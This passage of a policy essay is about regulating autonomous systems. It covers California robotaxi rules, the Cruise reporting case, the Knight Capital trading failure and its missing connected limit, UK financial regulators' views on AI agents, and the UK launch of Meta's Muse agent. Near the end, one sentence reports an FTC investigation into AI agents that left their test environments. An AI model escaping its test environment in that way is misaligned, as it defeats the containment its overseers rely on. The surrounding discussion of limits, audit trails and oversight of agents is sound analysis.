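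NHTSA relies heavily on companies' crash reports, like the ones Cruise got wrong. In 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. It also lost a substantial part of its staff in that year's federal job cuts, including people from its small office for automated vehicles, so it has fewer people to read the reports.

### Ticketing a car with no driver

When a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno in 2025, the officers could not write a ticket because California law required them to issue it to a licensed person. This legal gap existed because the law was written for human drivers.

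The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) explains that since 1 July 2026 the police have been able to send a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The DMV then reviews the incident and investigates if necessary. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The police can therefore now give the DMV an account of a car's behaviour that is independent of the company.

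The same package of rules requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and lets local officials electronically order robotaxis out of an emergency area. A further rule penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). State senator Dave Cortese told CBS News that the DMV's rules may not change much in the short term (*Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*). He has proposed limiting how many cars one remote operator may watch, to address the same problem faced by the invented lender's supervisor, who has 3,000 accounts a day.

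### The British standard

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is more demanding than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British courts already judge human drivers by what a competent and careful driver would do.

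The Act also requires each authorised vehicle to have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. A person sitting in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. California took a similar approach when it addressed its traffic notices to manufacturers, but Britain did so before robotaxis were common on its roads. The Act makes it a crime for a responsible company to give false safety information or withhold it, which is close to what Cruise did. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system working by the second half of 2027, so there is much less evidence of how the Act works in practice than there is for California's permits.

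The Act gives no crash rate that would count as careful and competent. Someone still has to decide what evidence is enough.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven. A robotaxi company that has had no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars do better than that. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles would be *e* raised to the power −*rm*, where *r* is the human death rate. This falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3, and 3 divided by 0.000000012 is 250 million. After one death, the company would need about 395 million miles.

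Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. If robotaxis killed 20% fewer people than human drivers, they would kill about 43 people over 4.5 billion miles, compared with 54 for human drivers. It would take about that many miles to rule out luck as the cause of the difference at the same level of confidence.

California's 50,000 test miles are one five-thousandth of 250 million. US drivers have a police-reported crash about once every half a million miles, so even a mediocre driver would probably complete the test without one. The test can expose a car that cannot drive, but it provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before October 2023, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to cause 0.06 deaths.

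No company could gather much better evidence about deaths before deployment. A test fleet of 50 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need 91 years to cover 250 million miles. A fleet of 3,900, about the number Waymo recalled in June, would need 14 months. The strongest evidence about deaths can therefore come only from cars already carrying the public. This is the best argument for expanding in stages and for giving the regulator the power to reverse a stage.

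Injury crashes are more common than fatal ones, and the companies' evidence on them is good. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied injury claims from 25.3 million driverless miles and found two, where human drivers would have been expected to produce about 26. Even allowing for luck, Waymo's true average over that distance is unlikely to have been above about seven claims, more than 70% below the human figure. Waymo has an interest in the result, but an insurer loses money if it misjudges risk. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is still falling.

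Raw crash counts can also make an operator look more dangerous than it is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 (94%) of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. But Waymo also has by far the largest fleet, and the figure does not show who was at fault.

Cars with a good average safety record can also handle particular situations badly. Waymo's cars may well be safer than human drivers overall and still endanger people repairing a freeway. Cruise's overall record, which Vogt relied on, did not show how its cars would behave with a person trapped underneath. Both times, the DMV acted on how the cars handled one kind of situation. A regulator could likewise conclude that a generally careful and competent driver had a problem with construction zones before she had killed several road workers.

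### Why general-purpose agents are harder to license

The DMV can license robotaxis because driving is a single task that can be measured in miles. A mile driven by Waymo is roughly comparable to a mile driven by Cruise, and decades of records show how often human drivers crash. An AI office assistant that reads email and ranks job applicants does work that has no common unit, and for much of that work nobody has counted how often people make mistakes.

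The DMV can also limit where a robotaxi operates, because freeways are easy to tell apart from streets. A regulator could set similar limits for an agent by restricting its tools or the amount of money it can move. But the deployer can connect new tools in an afternoon, so the regulator would have to approve each combination or accept that its approval applies to an earlier version of the system. Software updates change robotaxis too, but the vehicles still do the same job.

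Bystanders help to regulate robotaxis because the cars operate in public. The Cruise car left a trail of blood on the street in front of witnesses, and a driver filmed the Waymo car trying to pass the police. If the city's fire department had not asked questions, the DMV might have gone on believing that the Cruise car had stopped. Most agents do work that would never involve a fire department, and a borrower whom the lender's agent treats unfairly sees only her own case.

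Permits could still suit agents that do one consequential task, such as approving loans. The regulator would at least have a list of the lenders using them, and could suspend an agent without first winning a lawsuit. However, testing the agent would raise the same sample-size problem, as would any scheme that grades agents by competence. To show with 95% confidence that the agent makes a serious error in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, the lender would need 30,000 randomly chosen cases with no serious errors. The agent handles that many in ten days, but a supervisor who can properly review 60 a day would need 500 working days, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

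## Automated trading: supervising machines faster than people

California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise after one of the company's cars dragged a woman along a street. On a stock exchange, a faulty program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before its owner works out which program is at fault. American financial regulators have been dealing with this problem since at least 2010. Most of the software they supervised followed fixed instructions and was much simpler than an AI agent. But it traded without a person approving each step, and faster than anyone could watch.

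### Five months to explain half an hour

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010) put the fall in the Dow Jones index at nearly 1,000 points.

Markets were already nervous about Greece that day. At 2:32 p.m. Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth $4.1 billion. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official finding that the firm set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

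Such a program sells faster when trading volume rises, even if volume is rising because prices are collapsing. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of all trading, but their net holdings grew by only about 200. All the trading in those 14 seconds added about 5,000 contracts to the selling program's target for the next minute. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when it resumed.

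The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures, had to explain what had happened. They published preliminary findings after 12 days. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the work included data on more than 19 billion shares and the best prices for more than 7,800 securities at every exchange in every millisecond of the day.

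The investigators did not blame any single firm. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", because the large sale hit a market that was already short of buyers and the disruption then spread from futures to shares. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

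Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million to a software error on 1 August 2012. The SEC traced the error back nine years in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router was a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders if anyone switched it on.

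In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no procedure for a colleague to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the other seven servers worked correctly, but the missed one ran Power Peg and turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades.

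From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up soon after the opening, but the account mixed shares from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the shares came from. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

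After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, which affected other investors.

### What a connected limit would have saved

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. Most of the rule had applied since July 2011. Brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange must have controls designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The broker chooses the limit, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

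Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to the router. An automatic link would have greatly reduced the loss. Knight's unwanted positions, counting shares bought and shares sold, reached $6.65 billion in about 2,700 seconds, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. The firm lost $460 million on them, an average of about 7 cents per dollar. The table applies both averages to earlier stopping points.

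| What stops the router | Time taken | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit of $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| Automatic limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| Automatic limit of $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $500 million | $35 million |
| A person, after five minutes | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
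| What happened | About 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Knight's positions did not grow at a steady rate, and smaller ones would probably have lost less per dollar, since its own trades were moving prices. The estimates are still good enough to show that the exact limit hardly matters. Even a limit of $500 million, which leaves room for a great deal of ordinary trading, would have prevented more than 90% of the loss. Knight would still have lost $51 million if a supervisor had shut the system down after five minutes.

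Knight could also have compared the number of shares leaving the router with the number customers had ordered, a check that needs no dollar limit. The SEC criticised the firm for not doing this. Another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but did not send that information to the router.

An existing rule did not prevent any of this. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, believing that he was certifying compliance itself. Eight senior employees had signed statements containing a similar mistake. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks used test data to quote real prices. It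 fixed that system but did not look for the same weakness elsewhere.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced the settlement more than 14 months after the error, as the first enforcement action under the market access rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm, so it added little deterrence. The rule's wording is more useful to other regulators, because the SEC had to show that Knight's controls were not reasonably designed but did not have to show that anybody at Knight knew about the fault or intended the trades. A debt collection law that forbids "knowingly" misleading borrowers is much harder to apply to an agent.

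### A record of every order

Limits stop errors without showing what caused them, so the SEC wanted a single database of orders from every exchange and broker, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

Regulators previously had to piece events together from separate sources. One was a system for requesting records from brokers, which covered only completed trades and so missed the orders that "spoofers" place and then cancel to create a false impression of demand. CAT links each order's whole history, from the customer's instruction to its execution or cancellation.

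The SEC proposed the database in May 2010, 20 days after the flash crash. It adopted the rule in July 2012, two weeks before Knight's error, and approved the exchanges' plan for building the system in 2016. The exchanges reported in July 2024 that it was fully working, more than 14 years after the proposal. The database still would not have recorded the sale that set off the flash crash, because it covers shares and options, and Waddell & Reed was selling futures.

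The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) compares the audit trail's original cost estimate of $55.8 million a year with a 2025 budget of more than $248 million. Cuts have since reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million. Growth in trading caused part of the overrun. Planners expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If records and events are roughly comparable, the budget grew more than fourfold while the data grew more than tenfold, so each record cost less than half of what planners expected. Brokers still had to pay the higher total, and many objected.

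In July 2025 a federal appeals court cancelled the SEC's scheme for sharing the database's cost but left the database in place. According to National Law Review (2025), the court objected that the exchanges could pass all their costs to brokers while keeping control of the budget, and that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. In 2026 the SEC adopted a two-year replacement under which the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Opponents have challenged this arrangement in court too. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the database at all.

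Privacy was the other objection. Peirce, in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, called CAT "expensive, contentious, and perilous to privacy". The concern is serious, because a file linking investors' names to all their trades would be valuable to a hacker and tempting to a government. The SEC dropped social security numbers from CAT in 2020 and has since dropped names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is.

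In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Atkins (2026) set out a plan in August for the SEC to run the CAT database itself and explore paying for it from congressional funds or transaction fees. The change would probably not be complete until late 2027. SIFMA, the industry lobby, had asked for much the same in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* (2026). Public funding would bring the system closer to elected politicians, but it would also let a future Congress underfund it.

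### Who answers for an AI agent in finance?

Mills (2026) led *The Mills Review* for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets. The review studied how AI agents will affect banking, insurance and other retail finance in Britain. It describes five roles for a person working with AI. An operator uses it as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts alongside it, a consultant decides on its recommendations, an approver authorises actions it has prepared, and an observer watches while it acts within agreed limits. Knight's staff were observers, except that their system had no agreed limits.

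British law makes named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a financial firm. No firm that Mills consulted wanted to change this, and he agrees that the regime still applies to AI. But he expects it to come under strain as people move towards observing AI systems, because responsibility becomes harder to trace when models change and suppliers are outside the firm. Reed and colleagues stress how hard an autonomous system's mistakes are to foresee, and expect supervision after the event to become ineffective.

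Knight's case suggests a partial answer. A manager does not have to predict what an agent will do to certify that it cannot move more than $100 million, because engineers can test that limit without understanding the model. This works less well for harms that nobody can express as a simple limit, such as unsuitable advice.

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, criticised regulators' "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on how well senior managers must understand the AI they oversee (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). It also asked for stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. More than three-quarters of British financial firms already use AI (FStech, *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector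 risks crisis*), though most of that use does not involve agents acting alone.

The committee can't impose legal obligations, so the regulators decide how much of this to do. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expected the FCA to leave the senior managers regime unchanged and to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

In the United States, banking agencies and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, increasingly expect firms to deal with unauthorised actions by AI agents and poor supervision of them. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to manage agents somewhat like employees. A company would distinguish what an agent can reach from what it is allowed to do, and back up written instructions with technical barriers such as permissions and approval steps. It would also test agents under pressure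 and suspend any that exceeded their authority. Knight's case supports the advice about barriers, because telling an agent in writing not to spend more than $2 million is much like setting a $2 million limit without connecting it.

### Agents that act alike

Limits on individual firms do not protect a market when many firms do the same thing at once. Mills warns that firms relying on the same few AI models may behave alike, an effect known as herding, and that a regulator checking one firm at a time would not see it.

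Suppose 50 firms each let an agent sell up to $100 million of shares, and each agent has a 5% chance of selling the full amount when a certain kind of bad news arrives. If the agents decide independently, two or three will typically sell, and the chance that ten or more do so is about 1 in 6,000. If all 50 agents run on the same model and react identically, there is a 1 in 20 chance that they sell $5 billion in total, more than the order that set off the flash crash. The average amount sold is $250 million in both cases, and every firm stays within its limit.

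Real agents would fall between these extremes because firms give them different data, goals and instructions. Human traders also copy one another, and so did the simpler programs of 2010. The size of the extra risk from shared models is therefore unknown. Mills gives reasons to expect such a risk but no measurements of it. This is a good reason to run stress tests that put many firms' agents into one simulated market, since testing each agent alone would miss the effect.

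The Treasury Committee also recommended that the government designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", which would bring them under financial regulators' oversight, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*. Designation would help with outages as well as herding, because one provider's failure could disrupt many firms at once, but it would not require firms to use different models.

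### Regulators with agents of their own

The FCA regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more for money laundering, mainly lawyers, accountants and similar businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June 2026 that the FCA was exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, using a billion rows of data a day. At one row a second, it would take almost 35,000 people working eight hours each to read a day's data.

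Mills recommends going further, with AI that continuously looks for patterns across firms while FCA staff keep the key decisions. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* notes that the AI would prepare actions but a person would have to approve them, and that the approach depends on firms promptly supplying structured data.

Such a system could overwhelm supervisors with false alarms. If it screened all 95,500 firms every week and wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to clear 955 innocent firms each week. A-Team Insight adds that a pattern across firms does not prove misconduct, and that firms should be able to challenge an agent's conclusions just as regulators challenge the firms' own. A regulator that buys its model from the same few companies that supply the firms could also miss the errors that the firms' agents make.

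### What finance has that other sectors lack

American regulators gained some control over machines that act faster than people. They can require limits that take effect in time, punish a firm for not having them, and reconstruct what happened across the whole share market. Their success is incomplete, since Knight failed a year after the rule began to apply, and nobody can count the disasters the limits have prevented. It also depended on conditions that most users of AI agents do not share.

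Brokers need a licence, and other investors reach the exchanges through them, so the SEC could cover almost everyone who trades by writing a rule for a limited number of known firms. By contrast, New York's enforcers did not know which employers used hiring software, and nobody has a list of the companies that let an agent read their email.

Share trades are also easy to record in a common format, since every order has a security, a price, a quantity and a time. Even so, CAT took 14 years to put in place and led to a fight over costs. An agent that interviews job applicants or negotiates with suppliers produces conversations, and regulators would have to decide what to record from them before they could compare one firm's agent with another's.

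The harm Knight caused was obvious within the hour, and Knight bore most of it, so other brokers had a self-interested reason to install limits. The invented lender has the opposite incentive, because calling a borrower eleven times may bring in money. Its regulator could still use the idea of a connected limit. If the phone system refused a sixth call to the same person in a week, the borrower would get at most five, whatever the agent decided. A limit like this could not stop the agent from offering women worse terms, because that pattern shows up only in data on many borrowers.

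Finance also has specialist regulators. The SEC and CFTC had staff who could spend months studying one afternoon's trading, while New York's DCWP began enforcing its hiring law without comparable expertise. Even the experienced FCA plans to build AI agents because its staff cannot read everything firms already send it.

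## Meta's Muse in the United Kingdom: existing regulators, existing law

On 24 November 2026 Meta launched an AI agent called Muse in the United Kingdom. Muse shops, writes emails, fills in forms and books travel for individual users. Its partners include Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Trainline and easyJet, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta's AI assistant*. Some partners have connected their apps to Muse, and elsewhere it uses the shop's website (The Paypers, *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*, 2026). Meta says that Muse cannot buy anything or send an email until the user approves.

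Meta built the agent and runs the service, so it is both the developer and the deployer. Britain has no general AI statute, and four regulators had to supervise Muse with the laws they already enforced.

### Four regulators and no AI act

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law. The Information Commission (ICO) enforces data protection law, Ofcom regulates communications and online safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates finance. The four have worked together since 2020 in a voluntary body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), according to Mondaq's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026). The article also relayed a press report that the government was unlikely to announce an AI bill that May.

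Ministers have asked existing regulators to adapt, writing to 19 of them to request a plan for supporting safe AI and a progress report every year (DSIT and DBT, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*). Kendall and Kyle (2026) gave a clear political steer in the letter's opening, calling economic growth "a top priority for the government" (*How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*).

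The four regulators set out their view of agents in a discussion paper, DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). It was not a statement of policy, but all four agreed that existing law applies to agents. They gave the example of a shop's AI assistant, which could raise questions for all of them at once. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* argues that the British approach has a weakness, because it divides regulation by sector and an agent can cross several sectors in one task.

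### Did the regulators keep up?

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | The CMA publishes guidance on AI agents and consumer law; the four regulators publish their paper on agents |
| September | Meta launches Muse in the United States |
| October | Meta tells the FCA that it plans a UK launch |
| 30 October | The four regulators publish a joint statement on personal agents and existing law |
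| 16 November | They write jointly to ministers |
| 24 November | Muse launches in the UK; the CMA, ICO and FCA publish statements |
| Spring 2027 | The ICO's guidance on agents is due |

UK consumer and data protection law applied to Muse from its first day, and the CMA had published its guidance eight months earlier. The pacing problem usually refers to legislation that lags behind technology, which was not the case here. By contrast, the EU's duties on deployers of high-risk systems will not start until December 2027.

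The ICO's guidance will come months after Muse's UK launch. Malcolm (2026), writing for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, acknowledged that agents raise new legal questions, such as how to keep data secure when an agent's permissions keep changing. The ICO stopped collecting evidence on such questions only the week before Muse launched. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks, or about 2.6% of the population. At the same rate, Muse would have about 1.8 million British users by early January, at least two months before the guidance appears.

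The regulators' description of the technology also went out of date quickly. In March they wrote that most agents in use needed close supervision and handled only tasks with a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. Less than six months later, Americans were using Muse to book their travel.

The regulators also heard late from the companies. In November the DRCF (2026) complained in its joint letter to the Chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the minister for AI that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Meta gave the CMA and the FCA only weeks' notice. Still, Muse had been on sale in America since September, so the regulators could have read its terms and watched it work there before Meta contacted them.

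### What the regulators obtained

The CMA obtained changes to Meta's contract with its users. In its launch-day statement, the CMA (2026) said these made the terms "fairer for consumers", but it did not list the changes. It has not formally approved Muse.

El Balad's *بوليتيكو*, an Egyptian article, summarises the main differences that Politico found between the British and American terms. In the United States, Meta generally caps what it will pay a user at $250, except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence. The British terms have no such cap and hold Meta to "reasonable skill and care". Some of this difference may have existed before the talks. British law also includes the same standard of care in consumer contracts automatically, so part of what the CMA won was an accurate statement of rights that users already had. Such a statement is still useful, because a user who reads that she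 can claim at most $250 may not bother to complain.

The ICO secured Meta's voluntary agreement to monitor Muse and report to the regulator. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), this will let officials examine the technology, the user experience and the feedback as Muse develops. The statement does not specify how often Meta will report or any penalty if it stops. Still, the scheme goes some way towards the continuous monitoring that Gardhouse and colleagues recommend, which is more than New York's enforcers have for hiring software.

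The FCA's rules had the most visible effect on the product. American users can let Muse see their bank balances, investments and mortgages and ask it for advice on their finances, but British users cannot, Seers reports in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*. Meta wants to add banking features after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. Providing regulated financial services without authorisation is a crime in Britain, so Meta had a strong reason to hold those features back.

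### Talks without a power to delay

The CMA and the ICO got these concessions without using formal powers, but Meta knew they could punish it later. The law firm Ashurst explains that the CMA can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $16 billion. By comparison, Cruise was fined about $2.1 million in total for misleading its regulators.

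However, the regulators could not make Meta delay the launch. Consumer law did not require Meta to notify the CMA, submit Muse for testing or obtain approval. Data protection law comes closer to requiring a check before launch. A company must assess a risky use of personal data before starting it, and consult the ICO if it cannot reduce a high risk. But the company makes that assessment itself, so the ICO depends on Meta's judgement of its own product.

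The FCA proposed a joint test of Muse before the launch, but Meta declined, according to Stenlund's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* (2026). Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said that such tests normally take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before (Media Drum World, *Meta's Muse AI shopper*, 2026). A test might therefore have delayed the launch past the Christmas shopping season. Meta says it "engaged constructively" with the regulators.

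Such a test might have been useful. Reuters reported the week before the launch that Meta employees had raised concerns about Muse, which in one case sent a message containing random bank balances. According to The Paypers, most of the reported problems are understood to come from a bug that Meta has since fixed. A regulator that has not tested Muse has to rely on Meta's account of the cause and the fix.

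California's DMV would not have been in this position, because Waymo must pass through the DMV's permit stages before it can carry the public. Requiring a permit for every personal agent would have drawbacks too. The FCA could barely plan one test in the time it had, and the CMA expects similar products to arrive within months.

### When an update changes which law applies

British law mostly attaches duties to activities, so an update that gives an agent a new ability can also create new legal duties. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending. The assistant's overall purpose stays the same if an update lets it recommend loans or help with applications, but its provider may have become a credit broker, which needs the FCA's authorisation.

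| New ability | Legal question it raises | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the user's inbox | What the provider owes to people who wrote to the user and never signed up | ICO |
| Collecting results from several websites | Whether the agent is now a search service, with duties to assess the risk of illegal content | Ofcom |
| Recommending a loan | Whether the provider is now a credit broker | FCA |
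| Acting with fewer confirmations | Whether users understand how much freedom they have given it | CMA |

The question about search services comes from Ashurst, and it may already matter for Muse, since Meta advertises it for finding cheaper energy deals.

The British approach handles this kind of change better than the EU's AI Act, under which an agent's risk class can stay the same when it gains a new tool. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that a product that needs no authorisation at launch may need it later. A company cannot avoid this requirement by calling itself a technology provider.

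But somebody has to notice that the activity has changed. The regulators expect firms to check each change against the law, so the firm that wants to release an update is also the one that checks it. Legal 500 suggests that partner companies protect themselves by contract. A shop might let an agent check the status of an order but insist on approving any update that lets it request refunds. The shop could then stop an update, a power the CMA does not have, but it would probably use that power to protect itself from unwanted refunds rather than to protect customers.

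### Answering for an agent as for an employee

Many regulators think no new law is needed. On this view, a shop is responsible for its AI agent just as it is responsible for a sales assistant who misleads a customer, even if the assistant acted on her own initiative. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the four regulators' October statement, explains how existing law applies to personal agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes their conclusion that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The CMA's guidance makes a shop responsible for its own agent even if another company built it.

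The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has reached the same position under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who dislikes regulation. In September 2026 he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws. If new laws become necessary, he does not want legislators to listen only to existing companies about how to regulate them. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised an agent to do what.

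This approach has several advantages over the special statutes in New York, Colorado and Brussels. A company cannot escape consumer law by giving a score 30% of the weight in a decision, or by carefully wording its product's purpose. A regulator usually does not have to show that anybody intended to mislead a customer, so the law can cover an agent's false statement even if no person knew about it. Criminal hacking law depends on intent, so it fits agents much less well. A law that covers every business also has fewer provisions for one industry to lobby against.

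Existing regulation has also produced results. In October 2026 the ICO said that 10 AI developers had changed how they handle personal data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Muse came to Britain with fairer terms and without its banking features. Customers may impose some discipline too. In a survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake, though people are often more forgiving than they say they will be in surveys.

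I find this argument convincing on who is responsible, but much weaker on whether a regulator will find out and whether it will act. General laws leave regulators a lot of discretion, so enforcement can depend heavily on who runs the agency. In 2024 Ferguson opposed the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. After he became chairman, the FTC cancelled the resulting order, although the law had not changed. He can also be forceful, as the FTC has more recently begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that left their test environments.

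British regulators face their own pressures. The head of the ICO resigned in June after an investigation into his conduct, and two days after Muse's launch the ICO (2026) and the government announced an independent review of the ICO's culture and governance. According to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, the CMA has a data and technology unit of 80 people, which is more than most regulators have. The government's emphasis on growth does not seem to have deterred the CMA from acting against Meta. On 30 October the CMA (2026) opened a formal competition investigation into Meta's terms for news publishers and other content businesses.

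Some uses also fall outside the four regulators' main concerns. Loosemore, who helped to set up the government's digital service, points out that people will soon send agents to use public services for them, and that no senior figure in government has published a position on this. An agent's mistake in a benefits claim could do more damage than a mistaken purchase. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She was asking about the developers of the most advanced models, but Muse's reporting scheme is also voluntary.

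### A flight at the wrong time

Suppose a woman asks Muse to book her a cheap flight to Málaga that leaves on Friday after work. Muse picks one that leaves at 6:40 a.m. It shows her a summary, she taps "approve", and she notices the mistake that evening. The ticket cost £160 and the airline will not refund it.

The airline described the ticket correctly and sold the one Muse ordered, so she has no claim against the airline. If Muse had bought the wrong kettle, she could have returned it within 14 days, as with most online purchases, without anyone having to decide who was at fault. That right does not cover flights, hotel bookings for particular dates or fresh food. Muse's partners include an airline, a rail ticket seller and several supermarkets.

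Her credit card probably won't help either. Under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, a card company shares liability for purchases between £100 and £30,000 when the seller breaks the contract or misleads the customer. The consumer organisation Which? says it is not yet known whether Section 75 covers purchases through an AI platform. Even if it does, she would probably have no claim, because the airline did nothing wrong.

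The principle that a deployer answers for its agent is harder to apply to Meta than to the shop, whose assistant works for the shop. Muse works for the user, who gave it instructions and approved the purchase. Meta promised to provide the service with reasonable skill and care, which does not guarantee that every booking will be right, and its terms warn that Muse may get things wrong. No court has yet decided what reasonable care means for an agent like this.

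Her chances depend heavily on the approval screen. The CMA says users must get the right information at the right time. If the screen showed the date and price but not the departure time, she could argue that Meta had asked her to approve something she could not check. If it showed 06:40, Meta would reply that she had read it and agreed. Approval steps protect users from some mistakes, but they also move responsibility onto them. According to the law firm Wiggin, the DRCF thinks leaving consumers to manage the risks of AI is unlikely to be enough.

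She would need Meta's record of what the screen showed and how Muse chose the flight. Data protection law gives her a right to ask Meta for her personal data, which should include much of that record. If the airline's own AI agent had told Muse the wrong time, the airline would be responsible, but she would need a record of the conversation between the two agents to prove it.

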